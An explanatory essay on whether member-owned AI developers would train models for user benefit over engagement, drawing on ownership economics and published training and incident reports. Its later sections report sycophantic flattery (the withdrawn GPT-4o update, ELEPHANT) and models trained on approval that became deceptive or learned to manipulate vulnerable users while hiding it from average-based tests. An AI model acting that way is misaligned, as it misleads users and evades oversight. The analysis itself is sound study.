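# Would cooperative or member-owned AI developers train models toward different objectives?

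## What is a model trained to do, and what does it mean to own its developer?

An AI developer is an organisation that trains models, which are programs that learn from data to produce text, images or actions. Most of the leading developers are investor-owned, meaning that the people who supplied the capital control the company and receive its profits in proportion to what they put in. A cooperative, or member-owned firm, belongs to its users, workers or suppliers, who usually have one vote each and run it for their own benefit. Very few cooperatives train AI models, but they are common in other industries. *Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann, 2006) lists the farm cooperatives that market a large share of basic crops in rich countries, the consumer cooperatives that distribute electricity in much of the American West, and Visa, which was once jointly owned by the banks that issued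 its cards.

Discussions of whether a cooperative or member-owned developer would train its models differently most often contrast engagement with user benefit. Engagement is how much and how often people use a product. User benefit is what the product does for them, by their own considered judgement or by measured outcomes. A model's training objective is whatever the developer rewards it for during training, together with the measures the developer uses to decide which version to release. Those release measures matter because a developer can change how its product behaves by choosing a different version, even if the rewards stay the same.

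### Where a developer's aims enter a model

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she skipped her sister's birthday dinner after a quarrel about money, and asks whether she was right. The chatbot could take her side, or it could say that her sister was probably hurt and suggest a phone call.

The first and most expensive stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. According to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), developers often first decide what the model is for and then collect data to suit. This stage rewards the model only for predicting what text comes next, so neither reply is rewarded as advice. The choice of text presumably still matters. A corpus full of forums where strangers bluntly tell each other that they behaved badly should make the second reply more likely than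 a corpus of greeting cards would.

Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, usually starting with examples. People or existing models write good answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Software can also pick the examples. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team took real users' conversations, had candidate models write several replies to each, and kept the top-scoring reply if it cleared a threshold. The final selection signals included a prediction of whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. This gives a reply that keeps the user typing a better chance of becoming an example for the next model.

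Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes replies, the developer's software scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, which predicts what raters would prefer. In the standard version raters see two replies, A and B, and pick one. The reward model learns to give each reply a number, r, such that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

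Raters have a 73% chance of preferring a reply that leads by one point, and an 88% chance if it leads by two. The formula includes neither the woman's welfare nor the company's revenue, so the result depends on the question the raters answered. Meta's annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were. If Meta had asked them which reply the woman would be glad of in a month, the same formula would have produced a different model.

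Developers can also learn from users directly instead of from raters. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's assistant would put a heart on a reply, which happens to about one message in a thousand. They chose hearts partly because they correlate with return visits. A rise of ten percentage points in a new user's share of hearted replies was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. They also name next-day return as a signal developers could use. They then trained three versions of one model, varying only the weight on hearts and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3.

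| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% |

Both changes are relative to a version with no weight on hearts. The helpfulness score comes from another reward model, so its fall is weak evidence that anyone got worse help. People tend to leave a heart as they sign off, and the model learned this association. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the version that weighted hearts most heavily, and the heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. A developer can therefore train for approval and get shorter conversations. Whether people like a reply, come back or get help are separate outcomes, and a developer can include any of them in the reward.

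Written rules can also shape what a model is trained to do. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a long statement of intended behaviour called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it commits OpenAI to optimising replies for user benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit users. Such a rule changes a model only if somebody trains or tests the model against it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) shows one way to do this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that users asked for personal guidance in about 6% of a large sample of conversations. An automatic classifier judged 9% of those conversations to contain sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The figure was 25% for relationship questions.

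Anthropic's researchers then wrote artificial relationship scenarios, had Claude produce two replies to each, and had a second copy of Claude grade how well the replies fitted the company's written constitution for the model. The model is therefore rewarded for answering the woman's question in a way that matches a text Anthropic wrote, whether or not she returns. The next model was half as sycophantic on relationship questions. Much else changed between the two models, and Anthropic does not credit the new training data with the whole drop.

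The last step is deciding whether to release a new version. Nie and colleagues tested each one for a week on randomly chosen users and reported the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of periods in the week in which a user engaged at all. Depth is the average amount of engagement among those who did. Neither figure would change if the woman rang her sister. The best versions raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 19.4%.

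OpenAI's release process is more mixed, and one failure shows how much the last step can matter. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists fixed test sets, safety checks, hands-on trials by staff, and small live tests that measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update whose changes included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in the live test liked it, so OpenAI released it. Within days, the company withdrew the update because it flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The testers' judgment was the better measure of user benefit, but OpenAI had given more weight to the user data. The company's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal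 that kept sycophancy in check.

One experiment closely resembles the woman's case. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those who got endorsement rated themselves about 13% more likely to use the model again and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Participants answered the questionnaire right after the chat, so we don't know who actually used the model again or apologised. Repairing the relationship also isn't always the right outcome, since some people in a quarrel are in the right. Still, a developer would release the endorsing model if it judged models by repeat use, and would probably release the disapproving one if it judged them by how many quarrels were repaired.

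Users' return visits are far easier to measure than whether advice helped them. Server logs record the visits, but finding out whether advice helped means asking people later. Anthropic concedes that its transcripts cannot show what users went on to do. A cooperative would also have to follow up with users to find out.

### The two rights of an owner

Hansmann defines a firm's owners as the people who hold both the right to control it and the right to its net earnings, which are what remains after it has paid its costs. He means formal control, so shareholders of a large company are still its owners even if they do little more than elect a board and vote on a merger, and do even that weakly.

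Such distant control matters because contracts and laws leave so much open. According to *An economist's perspective on the theory of the firm*, the owner of an asset has the right to use it in any way that a prior contract, custom or the law does not rule out. Hardly any contract or statute fixes whether hearts should weigh 0.1 or 0.3 in a reward. An engineer or a product manager picks the number, and the people who can replace the board have final authority over both of them.

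| Form | Who controls it | Who receives what remains after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned company | Shareholders, usually by number of shares | Shareholders, in proportion to their shares |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders, through directors who must weigh a public purpose in the charter against profit | Shareholders |
| Nonprofit | A board, with no owners above it | Nobody; the surplus stays in the organisation's work |
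| Consumer cooperative | Customers, usually one vote each | Customers, as refunds, lower prices or better service |
| Worker cooperative | Workers, usually one vote each | Workers, as pay or profit shares |
| Data cooperative | People who contribute data, usually one vote each | Contributors, as payments or services |
| Public body | Government, answerable to voters where it is democratic | The public, through budgets and services |

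These forms are less distinct than they look in a table. Hansmann calls the investor-owned company a kind of cooperative whose members supply capital, and he treats democratic governments as essentially consumer cooperatives. Many farm cooperatives allocate votes by the value of the crops each member delivers, so one member, one vote is common but not required. The nonprofit differs from the other forms because people control it but nobody is entitled to its earnings, so Hansmann describes it as ownerless.

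A data cooperative or data trust may control a pool of data without owning any AI developer. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes data cooperatives as putting the curation and analysis of data under member ownership, much as depositors own a credit union. It distinguishes them from data trusts, in which a trustee controls the pooled data under a legal duty to the people the data concerns. Either body can set terms for the use of its data, but whoever trains the model still chooses the reward unless those terms cover it.

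The term "member-owned" also doesn't specify who the members are. Users who owned the woman's chatbot would presumably want good advice at a low price. Workers who owned it would also care about pay and job security, and therefore about how much people use the product if revenue depends on usage. The novelists or counsellors whose writing went into the training data might want royalties, or a model trained not to imitate them.

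Firms seldom put groups like these together on one board, although doing so sounds fair. Hansmann observes that when a firm has more than a handful of owners, they nearly always belong to a single class with closely matched interests. Farm cooperatives, for example, typically stick to one crop so that members want the same things, even though handling several would be safer. He attributes this pattern to the difficulty of making decisions together, but acknowledges a lack of systematic evidence on how quickly mixed ownership dies out.

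Even a single class can want something that doesn't benefit it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. A users' cooperative that asked its members to score replies immediately after reading them could therefore end up training a model that flatters just as an investor-owned company's would, so how it gathers and combines their preferences matters a great deal.

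### Openness, consultation and "cooperative AI"

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Linåker and colleagues note that OpenAI released two such models under a permissive licence in August 2025. People who download them control their own copy and can post-train it toward a different objective, but they get no vote on what OpenAI trains next and no share of what it earns. Openness also doesn't imply any one kind of governance, since the 14 open projects whose developers Linåker and colleagues interviewed range from company-led efforts to decentralised grassroots ones.

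Consultation gives people a voice without either right. OpenAI invites public comment on the Model Spec and reports that many changes have come from it, but a cross-section of the company's own staff approves the final text. The difference from ownership shows when the public and the company disagree, because the company may lawfully act against the public's views. Garrido-Merchán draws a similar line. He argues that collectively governed resources differ most sharply from both firms and regulators in that most of the people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.

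"Cooperative AI" is a research field that studies how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people, for instance when two software agents negotiate a price. The name does not refer to cooperative ownership. Investor-owned companies can also build agents that bargain fairly, and a cooperative's chatbot may never interact with another machine.

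## Why might ownership change what a developer optimises?

Scholz and Tortorici, in *Cooperative AI?*, use the term to mean AI that cooperatives own. They call ownership the root issue in AI and say that demands for transparency and inclusion rarely confront it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) connects ownership to the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. It argues that developers working in an economy devoted to endless growth are unlikely to build AI that serves human wellbeing. One of its proposed remedies is to convert the core AI labs into not-for-profit bodies under collective ownership.

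They don't explain how a new owner would change a reward or a release test. To support their claim about ownership, they cite research suggesting that democratically run and not-for-profit companies are more likely to satisfy people's real needs. They also propose both changes at once, so even if the result were a success, we couldn't tell which change had worked. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes a milder claim, that misalignment depends on how people specify objectives, who has what information, and whose interests count in practice. A change of owner most directly affects whose interests count, and may do little about the other two.

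Economists have studied ownership in other industries for decades, and their work helps explain how ownership might change what an AI developer optimises.

### Two designs for one chatbot

Suppose a developer can tune a chatbot either for engagement (Design A) or to finish people's tasks (Design B). Each month, Design A gives each user $8 of true benefit, brings in $10 of advertising revenue per user and costs $4 per user to run. Design B gives each user $12 of benefit but brings in only $5, because people leave sooner and see fewer advertisements. It costs $2 to run, because shorter chats need less computing.

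An investor-owned developer funded by advertising picks A because its profit is 6, compared with 3 for B. A users' cooperative adds the benefit its members get from the chatbot to the profit, which also goes to them. It picks B because the total is 15, compared with 14 for A.

Now suppose the chatbot is funded by subscriptions instead of advertising. Assume for the moment that all users are alike and will pay up to what they think it is worth. B is worth $10 more than it costs, and A is worth $4 more. If users judge this correctly, both owners pick B, and ownership affects only who keeps the $10. But if users wrongly think A is worth $15, perhaps because it flatters them, an investor can charge $15 for A and earn $11, compared with $10 from B. The cooperative's members make the same mistake and also see A as $1 better than B, so they vote for A.

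| Who pays, and what users think A is worth | Investor-owned developer picks | Users' cooperative picks |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers; $8 (correct) | A, 6 to 3 | B, 15 to 14 |
| Advertisers; $15 (mistaken) | A, 6 to 3 | A, 21 to 15 |
| Subscribers; $8 (correct) | B, 10 to 4 | B, 10 to 4 |
| Subscribers; $15 (mistaken) | A, 11 to 10 | A, 11 to 10 |

The owners disagree in only one of the four rows, and only narrowly. A, the engaging chatbot, earns $3 more profit than B but gives users $4 less benefit. If advertisers paid $12 for A instead of $10, the profit gap would be $5, and even fully informed members would vote for A because the extra profit would exceed the benefit they lost.

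The table also doesn't show how far users can overrate A before each owner switches to it. With subscriptions, users have to overrate A by more than $6 before either owner switches. With advertising, the cooperative switches once its members overrate A by more than $1. The $5 difference is the extra amount that advertisers pay for A. On these assumptions, charging users protects them from their own taste for flattery better than giving them a vote does, which is a problem for the view that ownership is the root issue.

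Competition narrows the disagreement further. The investor who picked A assumed that users would stay. If a rival offers B free of charge, users who judge correctly will prefer $12 of benefit to $8 and leave. The first developer could pay them to come back, but even if it handed over its whole $6 profit they would get only $14, and the rival could offer up to $15. *Cooperatives vs. Outside Ownership* (Hart and Moore, 1998) derives a general result of this kind, in which an outside owner under perfect competition makes the efficient choice but a cooperative typically does not, partly because its members use any cost advantage to shelter themselves from competitive pressure.

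So the claim about ownership holds only if users can't easily leave. They may become stuck even if they had plenty of choice at the start. Hansmann gives the example of Visa, which Bank of America originally owned and licensed to other banks. The licensees worried that Bank of America could exploit them once they had committed to the card. Their resistance limited the card's growth, so Bank of America sold them the system. A firm that has built its software around one developer's model is in a similar position. To a lesser degree, the same is true of a person whose chatbot has stored two years of their conversations.

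### The customer who is about to leave

When users differ, an investor-owned developer can choose badly even without advertising. According to *the ownership of firms* (2018), a summary of Hansmann's book *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), Hansmann takes this point from a 1975 paper by the economist Michael Spence. A firm that offers everyone the same product at the same price sets quality to suit the marginal customer, who is only just willing to buy, but efficiency generally requires quality that suits the average customer.

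To see why, let P(x, q) be the price at which x people will buy a product of quality q. Hold the number of buyers fixed and improve quality slightly. The firm can raise its price by whatever the last buyer would pay for the improvement, and it collects that amount from everyone:

firm's gain = x × (rise in P for the last buyer)

buyers' total gain = x × (average rise in willingness to pay across all x buyers)

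The two are equal only if the last buyer values the improvement as much as the average buyer does.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 subscribers. Sixty are committed and would pay $25 a month, while 40 are wavering and would pay only $20, so the developer charges $20 and keeps them all. It can make only one improvement. Fewer factual errors would be worth an extra $5 a month to each committed user and $1 to each wavering one. A livelier voice would be worth $1 to each committed user and $3 to each wavering one. Without losing anyone, the developer could raise its price to $23 with the livelier voice but only to $21 with better accuracy, so an investor would choose the voice. Yet accuracy would be worth $340 a month to the users in total, compared with $180 for the voice. If the users owned the developer as a cooperative, they would choose accuracy by 60 votes to 40.

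If the proportions were reversed, the members would vote for the voice even though accuracy would still be worth more in total, because a majority vote reflects the median member's preference, not the average member's. Hart and Moore's second result is that members who all rank the options in the same order vote unanimously for the efficient one, while an outside owner typically caters to the marginal customer.

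Spence's point applies directly to how developers choose which version to release. Committed users come back whichever version they get, so a test that counts return visits mostly measures the behaviour of people who might not have come back. A subscription business that judged versions by retention would therefore be training for its wavering users, whether or not anyone there realised it. Quality could still be high, because if the wavering users were the ones who cared about accuracy, the investor would choose accuracy, possibly more of it than most subscribers wanted. A developer that sells several models, or lets people set the tone, doesn't have to pick one quality for everyone, so the problem is smaller for chatbots than for a bus timetable.

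### Quality that buyers cannot judge

Hansmann's best-known argument is about buyers who can't judge the quality of what they buy. Early in the twentieth century, farmers had no good way to check the contents of a bag of fertiliser or hybrid seed, and investor-owned producers exploited this, so farmers set up cooperatives to make and sell both. Investor-owned firms regained these markets only when buyers could verify quality, which federal disclosure rules helped them do.

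Life insurance is a similar case. An investor-owned insurer could gamble with the premiums or pay them out as dividends, and leave policyholders with the loss if it went bankrupt decades later. Until American states began to regulate insurers' reserves in the mid-nineteenth century, only companies owned by their policyholders could sell whole-life policies.

Hansmann has argued since 1980 that a nonprofit can be the best option when buyers are too scattered or too transient to run a firm. People who give to Oxfam for famine relief can't see whether the food arrives, and they could hardly organise to supervise the charity. A ban on paying out profits at least removes one reason to cheat them. Hansmann extends the argument to nursing homes, where sedating residents is a tempting way to cut costs and hard for outsiders to detect. He thinks pride, professionalism and identification with the organisation's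 goals keep nonprofit managers working properly.

Chatbot users are in some ways like those farmers. They can't see the reward that shaped a reply, and may not find out for months whether the advice was any good. But the farmers knew they couldn't judge the seed, so they needed a seller with no motive to deceive them, and a cooperative provided one. A user who enjoys flattery thinks the chatbot is helping. Customer ownership removes the seller's motive to exploit that mistake, but users would still make it, and as members they would also vote. O'Neill and colleagues observe that people don't always want, or even recognise, what is most likely to improve their long-term wellbeing. They mean this as a criticism of markets, but it also applies to members' votes.

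A cooperative could avoid the problem if its members accepted that their first impressions were unreliable and told staff to measure how the advice turned out. The $15 valuation of A would then fall to $8, and the cooperative would pick B. The farmers did roughly the same when they left the seed to somebody else.

A nonprofit can go further, because its managers are free to choose B even when users would pay more for A. But nothing compels them to, and legal scholars dispute how much the ban on paying out profits makes nonprofits trustworthy. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profit firms, and rejects the usual comparison of what managers of each would personally gain by cheating. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* objects that Hansmann's argument fits donors but not customers, and that nonprofits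 built around customers' needs solve a different problem. If that's right, we can learn something from charities about an AI lab funded by donations, but little about one controlled by its users.

A nonprofit's survival doesn't prove much about how well it serves its users. Hansmann points out that a nonprofit can last indefinitely while earning nothing on its capital, because it has no owners who expect a return. A nonprofit lab could therefore survive for years without serving its users better than the alternatives would.

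### Who watches the managers

If ownership protects customers in these ways, it may seem odd that investors own so much of the economy. Hansmann's answer is that ownership has costs of its own. He calls everyone who buys from a firm or supplies it a patron, and compares the costs of giving ownership to each group. The efficient owner is the group j with the lowest value of

C_j + Σ c_ij

where C_j is the cost of ownership when group j owns the firm, and c_ij is the cost to group i of dealing with the firm by contract when j is in charge. The sum covers every group. Making users the owners might reduce the cost of misleading advice and still be a poor choice, if users were bad at running the firm or if lenders would then charge it much more.

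Hansmann thinks that existing patterns of ownership should be roughly efficient where firms can change hands easily and the law doesn't favour one form. On that view, the shortage of member-owned AI developers is some evidence that member ownership is less efficient in this industry. The evidence is still weak, because the industry is young and the cost of getting started may exclude cooperatives before anyone learns how well they would perform.

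Owners bear risk, supervise managers and make decisions together. Hansmann doubts that risk matters most, because American families still own most grain farms despite volatile prices and little diversification. Supervision looks harder for a chatbot's users than for farmers, who know a good deal about the cooperatives that sell their crops and depend on them for income. In the advertising example, a member gains $1 a month if the cooperative picks B over A. Few people would spend an evening reading a report about reward weights for $12 a year, especially in a cooperative with a million members, where each can hope that somebody else will read it.

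Small shareholders are poor supervisors as well, so Hansmann concludes that the ability to monitor managers can't be decisive. He also thinks that pride, conscience and the law restrain most managers from outright self-dealing. But managers may still retain too much of the firm's earnings, as he sees in some mutuals and cooperatives, because this protects them in bad years and makes their organisation bigger. A manager who wants a bigger organisation has an obvious reason to want a chatbot that people find hard to stop using, so a cooperative could end up with Design A without any investor asking for it.

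Scholz and Tortorici, who favour cooperatives, concede much of this. They report that decisions tend to move to managers as cooperatives grow, and that most workers at Mondragon, the best-known cooperative network, are outside the cooperative structure. They also take seriously an old objection from the socialist Rosa Luxemburg that cooperatives competing with capitalist firms have to cut costs as those firms do.

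The theory therefore seems to favour a cooperative of businesses over one of ordinary chatbot users. A few hundred firms that had built products on the same model would have a lot at stake, know when it got worse, and want fairly similar things from it, much like the banks that bought Visa. It doesn't follow that a model trained for these firms would benefit the people who use their products.

### Amoral drift

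So far the investor has cared only about money. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, start from the observation that shareholders are ordinary people, many of whom would give up some profit to avoid doing harm. In their model each shareholder puts a weight λ, between 0 and 1, on damage to others, but only when they feel responsible for the decision. A shareholder votes for the clean option over the dirty one if

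λ > (dirty profit − clean profit) / damage.

In their example, a company can earn $100 and do no damage, or earn $150 and do $60 of damage. A shareholder whose λ is above 5/6 votes for the first option. The damage they have in mind is pollution, but the same test applies to the chatbot if we count users' lost benefit as damage. Design A earns $3 more than B but costs users $4, so a shareholder whose λ is above 3/4 would vote for B. An investor-owned developer would make the same choice as the cooperative if it held a vote and had enough such shareholders.

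The trouble is that shares can be sold. Suppose a company uses Design B, and its shares are worth $3 per user but would be worth $6 under Design A. A bidder who cares only about money offers $4 and announces that, if the bid succeeds, anyone who refused will have to sell at $3.50. Each shareholder knows their small holding won't decide the outcome. If the bid succeeds, those who accepted get $4 instead of $3.50. If it fails, they can buy back for $3 the shares they sold for $4. So everyone accepts, including people who would have voted against the bid, and the bidder switches to Design A and makes $2 per user.

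Nobody has a matching reason to take over a company that uses A and reform it, because the buyer would pay $6 for a company that would then earn only $3. Hart and Zingales call this one-way movement "amoral drift".

They also say that hostile bids of this kind are now rare in the United States, because court decisions have made it hard to punish shareholders who hold out and common takeover defences in effect force a bidder to win a vote. They think some drift may remain because boards and fund managers mistakenly believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both raising very large sums at the time. Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI within a few months of ChatGPT's launch.

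A founder who expects the company to drift from its mission can keep control through special voting shares, or write the mission into the company's charter. Hart and Zingales are sceptical about charters, including those of benefit corporations, because a mission is hard to define and harder to enforce in court. They prefer to let shareholders vote on policy. Members of a cooperative already vote, and a bidder normally can't take it over by buying shares one at a time, though members may still vote to convert it. Some apparent effects of member ownership could therefore come from having a real vote, which investors could have too.

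Hart and Zingales also question the common view that competition drives out good behaviour. When competition lowers prices, the dirty option earns less, so shareholders give up less by refusing it. Their reasoning changes when there are only two firms, because if the clean firm loses its customers to a dirty rival, the damage happens anyway. A developer would face the same dilemma, whoever owned it, if it stopped its chatbot flattering people and they moved to a rival that still did.

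### What each condition predicts

Ownership can change a training objective only if different kinds of owners have conflicting interests. Advertising can cause such a conflict, and so can market power over users who want different things. Members must also recognise what is good for them, or delegate the question to someone who can find out, and managers must act on the answer.

| Condition | Member-owned and investor-owned developers should differ when | They should look alike when |
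|---|---|---|
| Revenue source | Advertisers pay, and pay more for attention | Users pay, and want similar things |
| Market power | Users can't easily leave | Users judge well and have several close substitutes |
| Users' judgement | Members judge benefit correctly, or have staff measure it | Members trust first impressions, and both developers train on them |
| Control of managers | Members are informed and can replace the board | Members rarely take part, and managers seek growth |

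A developer's source of revenue could shape its model's objectives regardless of who owns it, which would weaken the case for member ownership. If an investor-owned developer gave up advertising but kept the same owners, and its model then stopped prolonging conversations, the change in revenue would explain the model's new behaviour. The fairest test of ownership would compare two developers with the same source of revenue and similar users but different owners.

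Farmers' cooperatives lost their dominance in fertiliser once anyone could check what was in the bag. This suggests that ownership should matter less among AI developers if independent testers learn to measure whether a chatbot's advice leaves people better off, and users pay attention to the results. Investor-owned developers would then have to compete on those results.

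## Do investor-owned developers train for engagement?

The engagement rankings and usage tests that Nie and colleagues reported show that Meta trains at least its AI characters for engagement. OpenAI and Anthropic have published nothing as explicit, and both say they don't aim to maximise the time people spend with their chatbots. Member ownership would matter only if a member-owned developer did something different from these companies.

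### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented failure is the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI had already updated the model five times in the previous year to change its personality and helpfulness. The new version combined several changes that had each looked good separately, including a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, fresher data, and better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations. OpenAI later found that memory could make flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

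OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong. They first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no pre-release test for it. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. The expert testers who felt uneasy were worried about tone and style, and none explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI had rewarded approval during training, and the live test it then used to check the result also mostly measured whether people liked the model.

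OpenAI's first account of the episode was *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. A few days later it also promised to block releases over problems such as sycophancy even when live tests looked good. Long-term satisfaction is presumably a better target than thumbs-up ratings, but users can stay satisfied with a sycophantic model for years.

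Advertising can't have been the direct cause, because ChatGPT carried no advertisements until February 2026. OpenAI was also formally controlled by a nonprofit at the time. But it did want more users and subscribers, which may explain why it gave user approval so much weight. These accounts come from OpenAI itself, and a company can blame a badly chosen metric fairly comfortably. But OpenAI also admits the more embarrassing fact that it overruled its own testers.

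### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they optimise

Three months later, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, which suggests that it was not trying to maximise time spent.

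In the same statement, OpenAI said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a form of engagement, so OpenAI accepted one measure of engagement even though it rejected another. People do return to useful things, but participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues also said they would return to a chatbot that took their side in a quarrel.

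OpenAI then began to sell advertising. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026), the company promised that advertisements would not influence answers and that it would not optimise for time spent. It planned to show labelled advertisements below answers to American adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan, and to keep them away from sensitive subjects such as mental health and politics. OpenAI's *Ad policies* extend this exclusion to personal vulnerability, including grief, loneliness and relationship distress, so the woman who missed her sister's birthday dinner might see no advertisements.

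To see what advertising changes, consider one more message from a user who pays nothing:

gain to the developer = (chance of showing an ad) × (chance of a click) × (price per click) − (cost of the reply)

Suppose, with invented figures, that one reply in five carries an advertisement, one person in a hundred clicks on it, and a click earns $2. The average reply then earns 0.4 cents. If it costs 0.3 cents to produce, the developer gains 0.1 cents. Without advertising, the developer would lose 0.3 cents, unless the reply helped persuade the user to subscribe. Advertising therefore gives the developer a reason to encourage free use, which it previously had a reason to limit. Consistent with this incentive, OpenAI lets free users opt out of advertisements if they accept fewer daily messages, according to *Testing ads in ChatGPT*.

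The formula doesn't include minutes, so OpenAI could keep its promise about time spent and still gain from more messages, particularly messages about things to buy. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), advertisers in most campaigns now either pay by the click or bid for particular outcomes. A short conversation about mattresses could therefore earn a good deal, while a long one about a family quarrel would earn little or nothing. This incentive differs from the one usually associated with social media, which is to keep people on the platform longer.

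In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic uses the example of a user who can't sleep to argue that an assistant without advertising would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one with advertising would also have to consider whether there was something to sell. Anthropic thinks that even advertisements kept apart from the answers would create an incentive to increase time spent and return visits, and it has promised to keep Claude free of them. The company has a commercial interest in making this argument, and used a Super Bowl commercial to do so, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The promise isn't permanent, since Anthropic commits only to explaining its reasons if it has to revisit the decision.

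OpenAI says it selects ChatGPT's advertisements separately from the system that writes the replies (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*, 2026). *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes an auction among advertisers and a custom language model that infers what a user wants over several messages and nominates possible advertisements. This separation should stop an advertiser's bid from altering a particular answer, but OpenAI could still choose, between two versions of the answering model, the one whose users clicked on more advertisements. OpenAI included usage patterns among its release measures in 2025 and hasn't published how it weighs them now.

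### How much advertising matters so far

By late 2026, advertising was a small but fast-growing part of OpenAI's revenue. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported that annualized advertising revenue rose from $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) put total annualized revenue at about $50 billion. Advertising therefore made up roughly 4% of revenue before the holidays and 6% at the peak.

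These shares are too small to show how OpenAI would behave if it depended on advertisers, as it may come to do. Axios reported in April that OpenAI projected $100 billion of advertising revenue by 2030, twice its current revenue from all sources. The company has also said it will look for "more native ways" for businesses to reach people inside ChatGPT. Forlini reports that revenue had been flat for two months and was about 20% below internal expectations, with a stock market listing planned for 2027. If OpenAI is going to weaken its promises about advertising, it would probably do so under conditions like these.

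Anthropic went public in November 2026 without any advertising business. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year from subscriptions and metered use, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). But metered customers pay according to how much text a model reads and writes, so the company could earn more from a model that used more text than a task needed.

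### Models that compete for approval

Experiments can isolate competition for approval from the influence of owners and advertisers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open-weight models sell products, campaign for election candidates and write social media posts. Another language model played an audience of varied people, who compared several attempts and picked the ones they preferred. El and Zou then trained the models to imitate the winning attempts. In a second version, the models also learned to predict what the audience would say about each attempt.

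| Task | Gain with the audience | What else increased |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | Sales +6.3% | Deceptive marketing +14.0% |
| Election campaigns | Vote share +4.9% | Disinformation +22.3%, populist rhetoric +12.5% |
| Social media posts | Engagement +7.5% | Disinformation +188.6%, promotion of harmful behaviour +16.3% |

The models became less honest even though they were instructed to stick to the truth. The increases are relative to the same models before this training, so the very large figure for disinformation doesn't mean that most posts contained it. Simulated audiences may also be easier to fool than people, and the models were far weaker than today's. But the experiment involved no shareholders or advertising sales, and a cooperative that trained its models on the replies its members chose would be using almost the same procedure.

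In an earlier experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a model on feedback from simulated users, only 2% of whom were open to manipulation (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The model learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. A release test that averaged over all users could easily miss the manipulation.

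Cheng and colleagues provide stronger evidence about flattery because they studied real people and widely used models. Besides running the experiments on quarrels, they compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often, including when users described deceiving or harming someone. A related paper, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), gave models each side of the same moral conflict in turn. The models told both sides they were right in 48% of cases. The woman and her sister could therefore ask the same chatbot about the birthday dinner and both be told they were right.

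*ELEPHANT* also found that preference datasets, the human choices that developers use to train reward models, tend to favour this kind of reply. That helps explain why flattery appears in models from companies that make money in quite different ways.

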